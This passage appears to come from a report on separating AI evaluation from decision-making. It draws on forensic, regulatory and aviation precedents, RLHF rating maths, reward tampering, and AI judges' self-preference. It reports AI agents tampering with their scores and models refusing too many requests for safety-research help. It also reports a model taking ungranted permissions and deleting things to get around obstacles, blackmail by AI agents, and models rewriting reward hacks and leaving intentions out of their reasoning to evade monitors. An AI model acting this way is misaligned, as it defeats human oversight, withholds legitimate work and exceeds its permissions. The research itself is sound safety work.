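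Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ruled out that explanation by assigning sides at random. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard measures of risk, and deceived them about who the client was. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer told half the experts that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He spent about 15 minutes with them, and they then scored the files for 100 dollars each.

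On a checklist for psychopathy, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person come within two points of each other 92% of the time. When Murrie and colleagues compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The effect was smaller on the other measure, which relies more on fixed facts and less on the expert's judgment.

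Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, reported that experts in follow-up surveys knew this kind of bias existed but often thought they were immune to it. Asking assessors to declare their own bias is therefore unlikely to reveal much of it.

Experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty was legal. Eighteen would accept capital cases only from the defence, and none would accept them only from the prosecution. Those eighteen opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for either side. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would deal with this source of bias but would not stop an expert from siding with a client after being hired.

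Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse and told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Those working for the alleged victim's lawyer rated the allegation's credibility at about 27 out of 100 on average, and those working for the defence at about 20, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The evidence that participants considered most important also leaned towards their client, and that difference was just significant (p = 0.047). The evidence for the two differences is almost equally strong, although only the second meets the usual 0.05 threshold.

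Otzipka and Volbert also asked about half of the participants to rate each piece of evidence against three competing explanations in a grid, but this did not significantly reduce the bias. Two other teams had run earlier experiments with the same letters from fictitious clients, and only one found the bias. The bias is therefore probably real but varies with the setting, and it may be larger when experts meet the client in person and expect to be paid for real work.

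Scoring a case file takes the same kind of judgment as reviewing a safety case, so the result is more relevant to safety-case reviewers than to people who run automated tests. A court at least hears from both sides and can see how much the experts disagree, while an AI company's executives may have only one report.

### Risk assessors and regulators in US agencies

An assessor independent of the decider may still produce an assessment the decider can't use. US agencies that regulate chemicals have had this problem for decades. Around 1980, critics suspected that regulators distorted the science on cancer risks to fit the rules they wanted, and an industry group proposed moving the scientific work to a central panel outside the agencies. Congress asked for a study, which the National Research Council published as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983).

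The council's committee distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how dangerous a substance is and to whom, from risk management, which weighs that estimate against costs, law and politics to decide what to do. It recommended that agencies keep the two clearly distinct, put each assessment in writing, have independent scientists review the important ones, and make the assessment public before deciding on a rule.

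However, the committee advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. Assessors have to make choices that the data can't settle, such as whether to count benign tumours in mice as evidence that a substance causes cancer in people, or how to estimate the effect of a small dose from experiments with large ones. These choices can determine whether a substance looks dangerous enough to regulate, and assessors in a separate organisation would still have to make them. The committee preferred to have agencies write guidelines for these choices in advance. It also thought separation would make it harder for regulators to understand the estimates they received.

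By 2009 the main complaint was delay. In *Science and Decisions*, another National Research Council committee advised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose major assessments could take more than ten years. The agency started work on the solvent trichloroethylene in the 1980s and did not finish until 2011. The committee saw a mismatch between the information assessments supplied and what regulators needed. Assessors could spend years refining an estimate of a chemical's toxicity without knowing which rules regulators were considering.

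The committee therefore wanted decision-makers involved before an assessment began. Regulators, assessors and affected groups would first agree on the problem and list the options for dealing with it. The assessors would then plan and carry out an analysis comparing those options. Before using the results, the agency would check whether they helped to distinguish between the options, and send the work back if they did not. The committee kept its predecessor's 1983 distinction between assessment and decision, and warned that regulators' preferences must not influence the results.

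Suppose executives are deciding whether to release an AI model to everyone, with a filter on dangerous chemistry questions, or only to approved customers. To choose, they would need to know how often people get past the filter and how much help those people then receive, which a test of the unfiltered model's chemistry knowledge would not show. If the executives describe both options before testing starts, the assessors can measure this without knowing which one the executives prefer.

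Both reports rest on the committees' experience and judgment, since neither committee compared agencies that had adopted its advice with agencies that had not. Disputed studies, repeated reviews and pressure from industry also delayed chemical assessments, so early involvement might have saved less time than the 2009 committee hoped.

### Accident investigators without the power to act

The US went further in air safety and put investigators and regulators in separate organisations. Since 1975, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the FAA makes and enforces the rules. As the FAA explains on its database of NTSB recommendations, the recipient may decline to act but must reply with reasons. Under *49 USC 1135*,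 the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to accept a recommendation in full, accept part of it or refuse it. The Secretary must provide a timetable for any changes accepted and explain any refusal in writing.

Recipients usually accept the NTSB's recommendations in the end. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives rates between 80.5% and 82.5% across all recipients for every year from 1988 to 2008. The rates change so little that they are probably cumulative. The FAA and the NTSB agree on a course of action about 80% of the time, according to an FAA fact sheet cited by the aviation journalist Pimentel.

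Other counts are less favourable. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 1,396 recommendations the NTSB had made to the FAA since 2000. Nearly a quarter had ended with action the NTSB considered unacceptable or were replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. Of the 187 still open, about one in three had received an unacceptable response. *Aviation Safety* (1996), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the FAA generally agreed with recommendations from the NTSB, the Transportation Department's inspector general and GAO itself, but had implemented only 64% of them by October 1995.

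Part of the difference comes from what counts as acceptance. By January 2009 the NTSB had issued 1,237 recommendations to the US Coast Guard and gave it an acceptance rate of 72.57%. The Coast Guard had completed 642 of them, or 52%, as recommended or better, and another 151 by alternative means that the NTSB accepted. The counts give 72.57% only if 22 recommendations that the Coast Guard had promised, to the NTSB's satisfaction, to carry out but had not finished are also treated as accepted. The total must also leave out 114 that the NTSB had reconsidered, replaced or dropped as no longer applicable, or that the Coast Guard had not yet answered. An AI developer that publishes how often it follows its assessors' advice could produce a similarly wide range of figures from the same record.

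A reply to a recommendation is due within 90 days, but according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, closing one usually takes several years. Aviation Week's *Report Says the FAA Is Slow to Adopt Recommendations* noted that the FAA met only a third of its deadlines for implementing recommendations from congressional auditors and the department. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the number of arrivals permitted per hour had contributed to congestion at the airport. The Air Current reports that the FAA is evaluating whether that number is appropriate, but will decide on any change only after an analysis in 2027.

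These records measure how often and how quickly a decider follows an assessor's advice, but not whether the decisions were better. The FAA has to consider costs that the NTSB can leave aside, so some refusals may have been right, and nobody knows what the FAA would have done without the NTSB. For AI, the time to action is the more troubling figure, because developers replace their models so quickly. But the NTSB can make recommendations before its final report, and AI assessors could likewise report an urgent finding before finishing their work.

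### Features of the splits that worked

Only the bank study compares combining the roles of assessor and decider with separating them. In Gujarat and in the experiments on forensic experts, every assessor reported to a separate decider or client, and the researchers varied whom the assessor worked for or depended on. The best evidence that splitting the roles improves decisions comes from a single bank, where the separate decider had the final say, took the blame for failures and had no reason to favour approval. The bank study cannot show whether a split would work without all of these conditions. The evidence that a split can fail when an interested party hires the assessor is stronger.

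The bank also avoided most of the delay. It sent only about one application in nine to a risk manager, using a cutoff fixed in advance, and the risk manager worked from a standard file. A developer could similarly involve a separate decider only after an alarm, and could record changes to test settings as the bank recorded changes to applications. In air safety, the law sets a deadline for the reply but lets the agency decide when to act. The EPA's assessments could continue for years without an agreed question or a fixed end date. Deadlines might have helped in both cases, although drug reviews suggest they can also make decisions worse.

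Findings went unused for two reasons. Gujarat's pollution board ignored audit reports because it didn't trust them, while the EPA's assessments often didn't address the questions regulators faced. Paying assessors independently and repeating their measurements can make a report more trustworthy but not more relevant, and assessors who have less contact with decision-makers may know less about what those decision-makers need. If executives at an AI company are ignoring its evaluators, the company should find out whether the problem is trust or relevance before separating the evaluators further from the executives.

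## Training on ratings, and keeping some checks out of training

Like the risk managers at Berg's bank, the raters who judge a model's answers during training gain nothing by judging favourably. But unlike the risk managers, who had the final say on a loan, raters have no control over what engineers do with their ratings.

### Four jobs and two parties

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Customers wrote most of the prompts. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked the language model's answers to others. The researchers trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. They then adjusted the language model to earn high scores from the reward model on 31,000 prompts, with no human rating the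 answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same stages, so these jobs have changed little, although AI models now do some of the rating.

| Job | Who did it for InstructGPT | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the guidelines | OpenAI researchers | Which qualities count, and which comes first in a conflict |
| Rating | Contractors | The order of four to nine answers to a prompt |
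| Training the reward model | OpenAI researchers | How rankings become scores |
| Training the language model | OpenAI researchers | How strongly to pursue high scores |

OpenAI's researchers did three of the four jobs. The people who trained the model also decided what counted as a good answer, and the raters applied that standard.

Some users asked for things that might be harmful, so a helpful answer was not always harmless. During training, the researchers prioritized helpfulness, but in the final evaluation they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater who followed the instructions could therefore prefer an answer in training and mark down a similar one in the evaluation without changing their opinion.

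The researchers also decided which objections raters could record. They first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. Raters instead ticked boxes for narrower problems, such as violent content or insults to a protected group. The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings, so its training data did not include the reasons for a low rank.

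A ranking also could not show that every answer was bad. The reward model learns only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the rankings equally well. The researchers had to choose the zero point themselves, and they set it at the average score of the contractors' own answers.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters might also misread what a customer wanted, because the raters had not written the prompts. A rater checking a shortened contract, for example, can judge its length and grammar but may not know which clause the customer cares about. Users know what they wanted, but they may reward flattery. This is a suspected cause of the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

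In return, the split removes one source of motivated reasoning, because a contractor comparing unlabelled answers has no reason to favour one version. Contractors do depend on the developer for work, as Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants they audited. This gives them a reason to follow the guidelines closely, even where they think the guidelines are wrong, but no reason to inflate a particular model's score.

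### How a divided vote becomes a score

A reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and produces a number, r(x, y). Its training data consists of pairs of answers in which a rater preferred y₁ to y₂. For each pair, engineers calculate a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the rater's choice:

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a rater prefers y₁. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss.

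Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about a medical symptom. Sixty prefer the cautious answer, and 40 find it evasive and prefer the direct one. If the cautious answer scores d points higher, the average loss is

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

Ouyang and colleagues explain that the gap d between two answers' reward scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will prefer the first answer. If 60% of raters prefer the first answer, the training loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, so d = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A 90/10 split would give a gap of about 2.2.

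The engineers who train the language model see that the cautious answer scores 0.41 higher. They can't tell from the score difference whether all 100 raters were nearly indifferent or 60 firmly wanted one answer and 40 firmly wanted the other. Either answer would do if the raters were nearly indifferent, but if they were split, the developer has to choose between the two groups or train the model to ask what the user wants.

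The next stage can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Engineers usually reward the language model for high scores but penalise it for moving far from its starting behaviour. If an idealised model starts by giving the two answers equally often and the penalty has weight β, the best policy gives them in the ratio e^(0.41/β) to 1. With β = 1, the model reproduces the 60/40 division. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1, so the model gives the cautious answer 98% of the time. The engineers, rather than the raters, chose this outcome when they set the penalty, perhaps without knowing that the raters had disagreed.

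*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that the way developers pool ratings determines which interpretations a model can still learn from. It cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. If the 40 raters in the example are mostly patients with long illnesses, the pooled score hides a disagreement the developer would probably want to know about.

### How often raters agree

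For InstructGPT, raters who produced training data agreed with each other on the better answer 72.6% of the time. Raters in a second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues compared these figures with one from an earlier project on summaries, in which researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. All three figures come from work with models of the GPT-3 generation. Today's raters compare much better answers, so agreement could now be higher or lower.

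An average can also describe very different situations. If raters split the same way on every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean a split of about 84 to 16. But the rate would be the same if raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. In that case, more than half of the comparisons would have no majority preference for a reward model to learn.

Recent work looks at disagreement among raters in more detail. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats inconsistency among raters as a sign of whether their ratings express real preferences, and finds that the inconsistency varies between subject areas and affects the pooled result. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI raters to predict how a group of people would divide among the possible labels, instead of a single correct one.

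Raters disagree for different reasons, which call for different responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists fatigue, expertise, culture and the design of the rating screen among the causes. Raters' standards can also drift over time, which a developer can detect with calibration tasks. But according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a typical dataset contains the prompt, the answers, the rater's choice and often the time. That is seldom enough to distinguish a tired rater from one with different values.

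A developer can find the questions that divide raters by having many people rate a small sample of pairs. It takes about 100 raters to distinguish a 60/40 split from an even one with reasonable confidence, so doing this for every pair would be too expensive. Whoever writes the guidelines can then decide what the model should do on these questions and record the reason. Otherwise, the strength of a penalty in the training code may determine what the model does.

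### Decoupled approval

An AI agent may be able to change the score it receives. A coding agent might, for example, edit the file that contains its test results. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a high score, so it would strengthen the editing. Separating the rater from the engineer doesn't prevent this, because even if both are honest, the agent can change the score before it reaches the training program.

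Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed asking the supervisor about a different action from the one the agent carries out. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The agent observes its situation.
2. The training program draws two actions independently from the agent's current policy, which is its set of probabilities for each possible action.
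3. The agent carries out the first action.
4. The supervisor scores the second action, called the query, by judging how good it would be in that situation. The first action may corrupt this score before the training program receives it.
5. The program uses the score to make the query more or less likely in future. It does not use the score to judge the action that the agent carried out.

Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. At first, it does each half the time. In ordinary training, the score applies to the action just carried out, so work earns 1, tampering earns 10, and the agent learns to tamper.

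In decoupled approval, the agent tampers in half of the rounds, regardless of which action the supervisor is judging. The average rating is therefore 1 + 5 = 6 for queries about work and 0 + 5 = 5 for queries about tampering, which preserves the true difference of 1.

The general proof uses the same cancellation. Let δ be the supervisor's true score for a query k, c the amount added by tampering, and π(k) the probability of choosing k. Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, changes the policy in proportion to the score times ∇log π(k), the direction that makes k more likely. On average,

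E[(δ + c)∇log π(k)] = E[δ∇log π(k)]

The term with c disappears because c does not depend on k and the average of ∇log π(k) is zero. Tampering makes the scores noisier but doesn't train the agent to tamper more.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The simulation stored each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. A program trained on the true rewards acted as the supervisor. The table gives the results for the policy-gradient version and for three comparison agents trained with a different algorithm.

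| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with scores the agent could not change | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, with or without decoupling. An agent trained on approval tries to do well on each action separately, so it has no reason to look for future chances to tamper. It still tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples. Decoupling reduced the tampering rate to 6%, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. With a second training algorithm, decoupling reduced the rate from 26% to 12%. Each figure is an average of only two training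 runs, though their results were similar.

The proof assumes that tampering raises the scores of all queries equally. In the example, suppose tampering added 10 only when the supervisor was judging tampering. Queries about tampering would then earn 5 on average and queries about work would earn 1, so the agent would learn to tamper. If it began by tampering in fewer than 10% of rounds, queries about work would still earn more. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest that the method may work reasonably well when such tampering is rare, but they did not prove it.

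This assumption limits the method's use for chatbots. A flattering answer influences the rater who reads it and so raises its own score, whatever else the model does. Decoupled approval is better suited to agents that could alter logs, scoring code or a supervisor's screen.

It also makes the supervisor's job harder, because a person can watch what an agent did but has to imagine the results of an action the agent didn't take. The simulated supervisor judged such actions accurately. Training ran for about 100 million steps, far more than people could score.

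### Detectors that stop working when training uses them

The tampering detector in the same experiment shows why engineers might leave an accurate check out of training. Uesato and colleagues first tested it on an agent it had not encountered before, and it caught every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent, penalizing it whenever the detector flagged tampering. The agent learned to move the blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

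In one case, when the agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, adding the penalty did reduce tampering, from 6% to 2%. Training against a detector is therefore most dangerous when the agent gains from the bad behaviour and the detector misses some of it.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its own monitors, which looks for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company described asking the model to rewrite records of reward hacking to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged every kind of hack often enough for Anthropic to treat the hacking as a severe problem. The model then had up to ten rounds of five attempts each and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the hacks dropped below that threshold.

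Anthropic doesn't train against this monitor, so it considered the second test unrealistically harsh. The test therefore supports relying on the monitor only while Anthropic keeps it out of training.

The same problem affects chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that this reasoning is informative because training does not penalise a model for what it writes there, and because the reasoning helps the model reach a good answer. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and often kept cheating.

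### Reasoning exposed to training by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic have both let training programs score reasoning that they meant to leave unscored. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three cases at Anthropic (CoT stands for chain of thought). The first, which Anthropic disclosed in 2025, concerned Claude Opus 4 and seems to have happened because the company had not made clear whether preventing this was a priority. The second affected fewer than 0.01% of training samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

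The third was much larger. Anthropic's April 2026 report disclosed that an error had given scoring code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, without being noticed at the time.

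OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported in May 2026 that the company had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training. A new automated system had found the errors. The company found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful to monitors, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

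Redwood Research examined an early draft from OpenAI and, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with the conclusions but explained how the tests could have missed a serious effect. The program that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. Suppose the model had mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of those and received a lower score each time. That would have affected only 15 in a million training episodes, but over a very long training run the model might have learned not to mention the desire. OpenAI's general measure of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning would have stayed about the same.

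The reviewer put the chance of this at perhaps 3%. The reviewer also pointed out that keeping reasoning out of scoring may not be enough, because training on a model's answers can change how it reasons. Developers also sometimes train new models on the output of old ones, which could pass on the damage.

Anthropic's estimates also changed. Its August report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), estimated that the company had trained on exposed reasoning in 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for the newer Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The 5.1% figure is lower than the 8% in the April report, but the two may not count the same thing. Anthropic admitted that it had found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them. In April it was uncertain whether the errors had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, according to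 Mowshowitz, it believed they had substantially reduced what a monitor could learn from that reasoning.

Redwood suspected that many teams had been building training tasks and that nobody was responsible for keeping reasoning out of all of them. It suggested that somebody read 100 random examples of exactly what the scoring code receives, which would take little work. If 8% of examples contain reasoning, the chance of missing it is less than one in a thousand. This wouldn't work for the smaller error in Opus 4.6, which 100 examples would have had at most about a 1% chance of revealing. For rare errors, a program can alter only the reasoning in many episodes and check whether the score changes. Redwood guessed that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

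### Choosing the best of ten versions

A check can lose its value even if no training program uses its results as a score. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that all misbehave in exactly 6% of cases, but the developer doesn't know this. It tests each version on a separate random sample of 500 cases and will release only a version that misbehaves in 5% or fewer of them.

Chance alone typically shifts a measured rate by about 1.06 percentage points (the standard error). Among ten equally good versions, the one with the best result will on average look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is, so its measured rate will be about 4.4%. A single version has about a one in five chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about nine in ten.

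The developer in this example ran a fair test ten times and kept the most favourable result. Nobody misread a result or wanted to. If a colleague then tests the winner on 500 new cases, the expected result is 6%, and the release will probably not go ahead.

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 0.6 standard errors with two to 2.5 with a hundred. It is smaller if every version is tested on the same cases, because an unusually easy set raises all their scores. Choosing by test score is sensible when the versions differ in quality. If the real differences are about as large as the chance variation, the winner of ten will be better than average by about 1.1 standard errors, and its score will overstate its quality by the same amount. The developer should keep that version but use a new test to estimate how safe it is.

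The new test becomes less reliable in the same way. If the winner fails it and the engineers make ten more versions and try again, it has become part of the selection. Anthropic's April report warns that repeated adjustment against an evaluation can have much the same effect as training on it. A developer can slow this decline by giving the held-out cases to somebody outside the training team, who runs them only on versions the team proposes to release and reports how many times they have been used.

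Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this has happened. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks (standard tests of whether a model behaves as intended), but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. A published score would be more informative if the developer also said how many versions it tested and whether it used the results to choose between them.

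### Acting on a finding without training on it

A developer can act on a held-out check's finding without using the check to train the model. This answers the obvious objection to held-out checks, that an unused finding fixes nothing. If a monitor catches a coding agent deleting a customer's files, the customer wants the deletions to stop and has little interest in preserving the monitor.

The simplest response is to withhold the model or restrict what it can do. Uesato and colleagues suggested this for their tampering detector, which failed as a training penalty but could still help decide whether to release an agent. The developer must still avoid repeatedly retraining the model until a version passes. If each bad version independently has a 10% chance of getting past the detector, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. After a failure, the decider should therefore ask what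 caused the behaviour and what has changed since.

Another option is to repair the cause of a problem, using separate material for each stage of the work. Anthropic describes keeping its monitors and audits out of training. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simple test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible repairs. The training data comes from a third source that resembles neither the test nor the monitors and audits. Staff can then use the original monitors to check whether the repair works in situations they did not copy.

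Anthropic used this method when Claude models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. It traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing training datasets, which had taught the model to react to the style of certain prompts. Correcting the imbalance reduced the refusals without any training on safety research requests. In another case, staff noticed during early internal use of Mythos Preview that the model sometimes took permissions it had not been given or deleted things to get around an obstacle. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour but did not imitate the settings where staff had noticed it.

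Finding a cause can take a long time. Anthropic needed several months to develop its remedies for blackmail by AI agents, which is longer than the usual gap between model releases. A held-out check therefore delays the repair, and the developer may have to restrict the model in the meantime.

For some faults, the developer can train on the finding directly and accept that the check loses its value. This is reasonable when a model that passes the test has, for practical purposes, stopped misbehaving. If a model refuses harmless cooking questions, training on examples of good answers will fix most of the problem, and the developer can write new test questions in an afternoon. Training on the finding is a poor choice for deception or tampering, because a model that has learned to hide the behaviour will also pass.

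The developer can also leave a fault in place and disclose it. Anthropic chose not to correct some of its models' behaviours, including whistleblowing, because it had not studied the causes well enough to design a sound fix. This keeps the check intact but leaves users with the fault, so somebody with authority over the release should make the decision, not just the team that wants to protect its test.

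## Choosing an AI judge that is independent of the model it judges

The reliability of a held-out check depends on the assessor that runs it. Much of the rating, grading and monitoring is now done by AI models, which researchers call judges. A judge may be the same model that did the work, share training data with it, or come from the same developer. Researchers have measured how each kind of overlap affects a judge's verdicts, and later studies with better controls found that some of the effects were smaller than first reported.

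### Judges that prefer their own answers

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. All three tended to prefer their own, and GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, the better the models recognised it, the more they preferred it. This suggested that models favour a text because they recognise it as their own.

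A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* with mathematics, coding and factual questions that have checkable answers. They looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

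Even the 86% doesn't prove favouritism, because a model that gets a problem wrong may be unable to spot any wrong answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Rerunning four earlier studies this way left only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference. For the news summaries, the effect reversed. When GPT-4's summary was the worse of two, GPT-4 gave it a 47% to 49% chance of being the better one, but gave an equally poor summary by another model a chance 18 to 23 percentage points higher.

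Some large models still favoured themselves after this correction. On a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B preferred their own wrong answers by 19 and 23 points, though each figure is based on fewer than 60 questions. A judge that can't recognise wrong answers to a question it got wrong itself will pass its own mistakes whether or not it favours them, so hiding which model wrote an answer would not solve that problem.

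Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove differences in writing style, they had each model choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 instead of writing. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and excluding two judges that barely distinguished between them, the researchers found that the remaining judges scored their own unlabelled selections only 0.003 points higher than those of other models.

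Labels had a larger effect. Selections averaged about 4.9 when the prompt labelled them as the judge's own and 4.5 when it labelled them as another language model's, regardless of who had made them. The selections contained no prose by the models, so the experiment did not test whether current judges favour their own writing style.

Khullar and colleagues found a similarly small effect, typically less than half a point out of 10, when they told monitors who the author of a patch was. Monitors were much more lenient when the patch was left in the conversation that had produced it. In the coding test, the monitor distinguished working from failing patches almost perfectly in every format if another model had written them, and did worse only on its own. Developers commonly test monitors on stored examples of other models' work, which will therefore lead them to overestimate how well a monitor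 checks its own work.

### Judges that resemble the model they judge

Using a different model as the judge removes self-preference in the strict sense, but the two models may still be related. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of downloadable models compare answers from all four families. The answers from each judge's own family came from a smaller or larger model, so no judge saw its own answers.

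A developer with several judges can measure a judge's bias toward its own model family by comparing how often it supports that family's answers with how often the other judges support the same answers. Awuni and colleagues did this with judges from four families and found an average bias of 6.7 percentage points, with 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. The more obvious measure is how much more often a judge supports its own family's answers than other families' answers. It gave a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge and none for the Yi judge, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

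Familiarity seems to explain much of this bias. Each word or word fragment in a related model's answer was about twice as predictable to the judge as one in an unrelated model's answer, and allowing for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. However, these models date from 2024, and more than half of their verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), this sensitivity to order has almost disappeared from language models used as judges in 2026, so the family effect may have changed too. The bias can also be unfavourable. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), two of six judges marked down answers from models that generate text in the same way as they do.

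Models from different families can also make similar mistakes. Two models that are each right on 80% of questions would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them by chance. If they do so on 87.2%, their agreement beyond chance is 60% of the maximum possible, since (0.872 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.6. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by taking the models' confidence into account.

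Researchers had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without giving the judges an answer key. The models also answered the questions as multiple choice, so the researchers knew how accurate each one was and which mistakes it shared with each judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked a much smaller Qwen model as right on 71% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B as right on 67%, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. This evidence is correlational, because nobody has made a model less similar to its judge to see whether the model's marks fall.

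The same study found that models make more similar mistakes as they improve, even when they come from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Having the same developer raised this rate by only about two percentage points on that leaderboard and about seven on another.

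Shared mistakes distort comparisons between models. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and marks a model's answer right if it matches its own. A strong model answers 90 correctly, including those 70. It matches the judge on the 70 and, at the 60% rate, on six of the ten that both get wrong, so it scores 76. A weak model answers only 50 correctly, all of them among the judge's 70. It also gets the judge's other 30 questions wrong and matches the judge on 18 of them, so it scores 68. The measured gap is eight points, although the real gap is 40. Kim and colleagues also found in their data that judges overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones.

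### Training data that came from the judge

Developers often train a new model, called the student, on answers written by an older one. If the older model or a related model later judges the student, it may favour its own style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained two copies of a small Mistral model, one on each set of answers. Both source models then judged the two students against each other.

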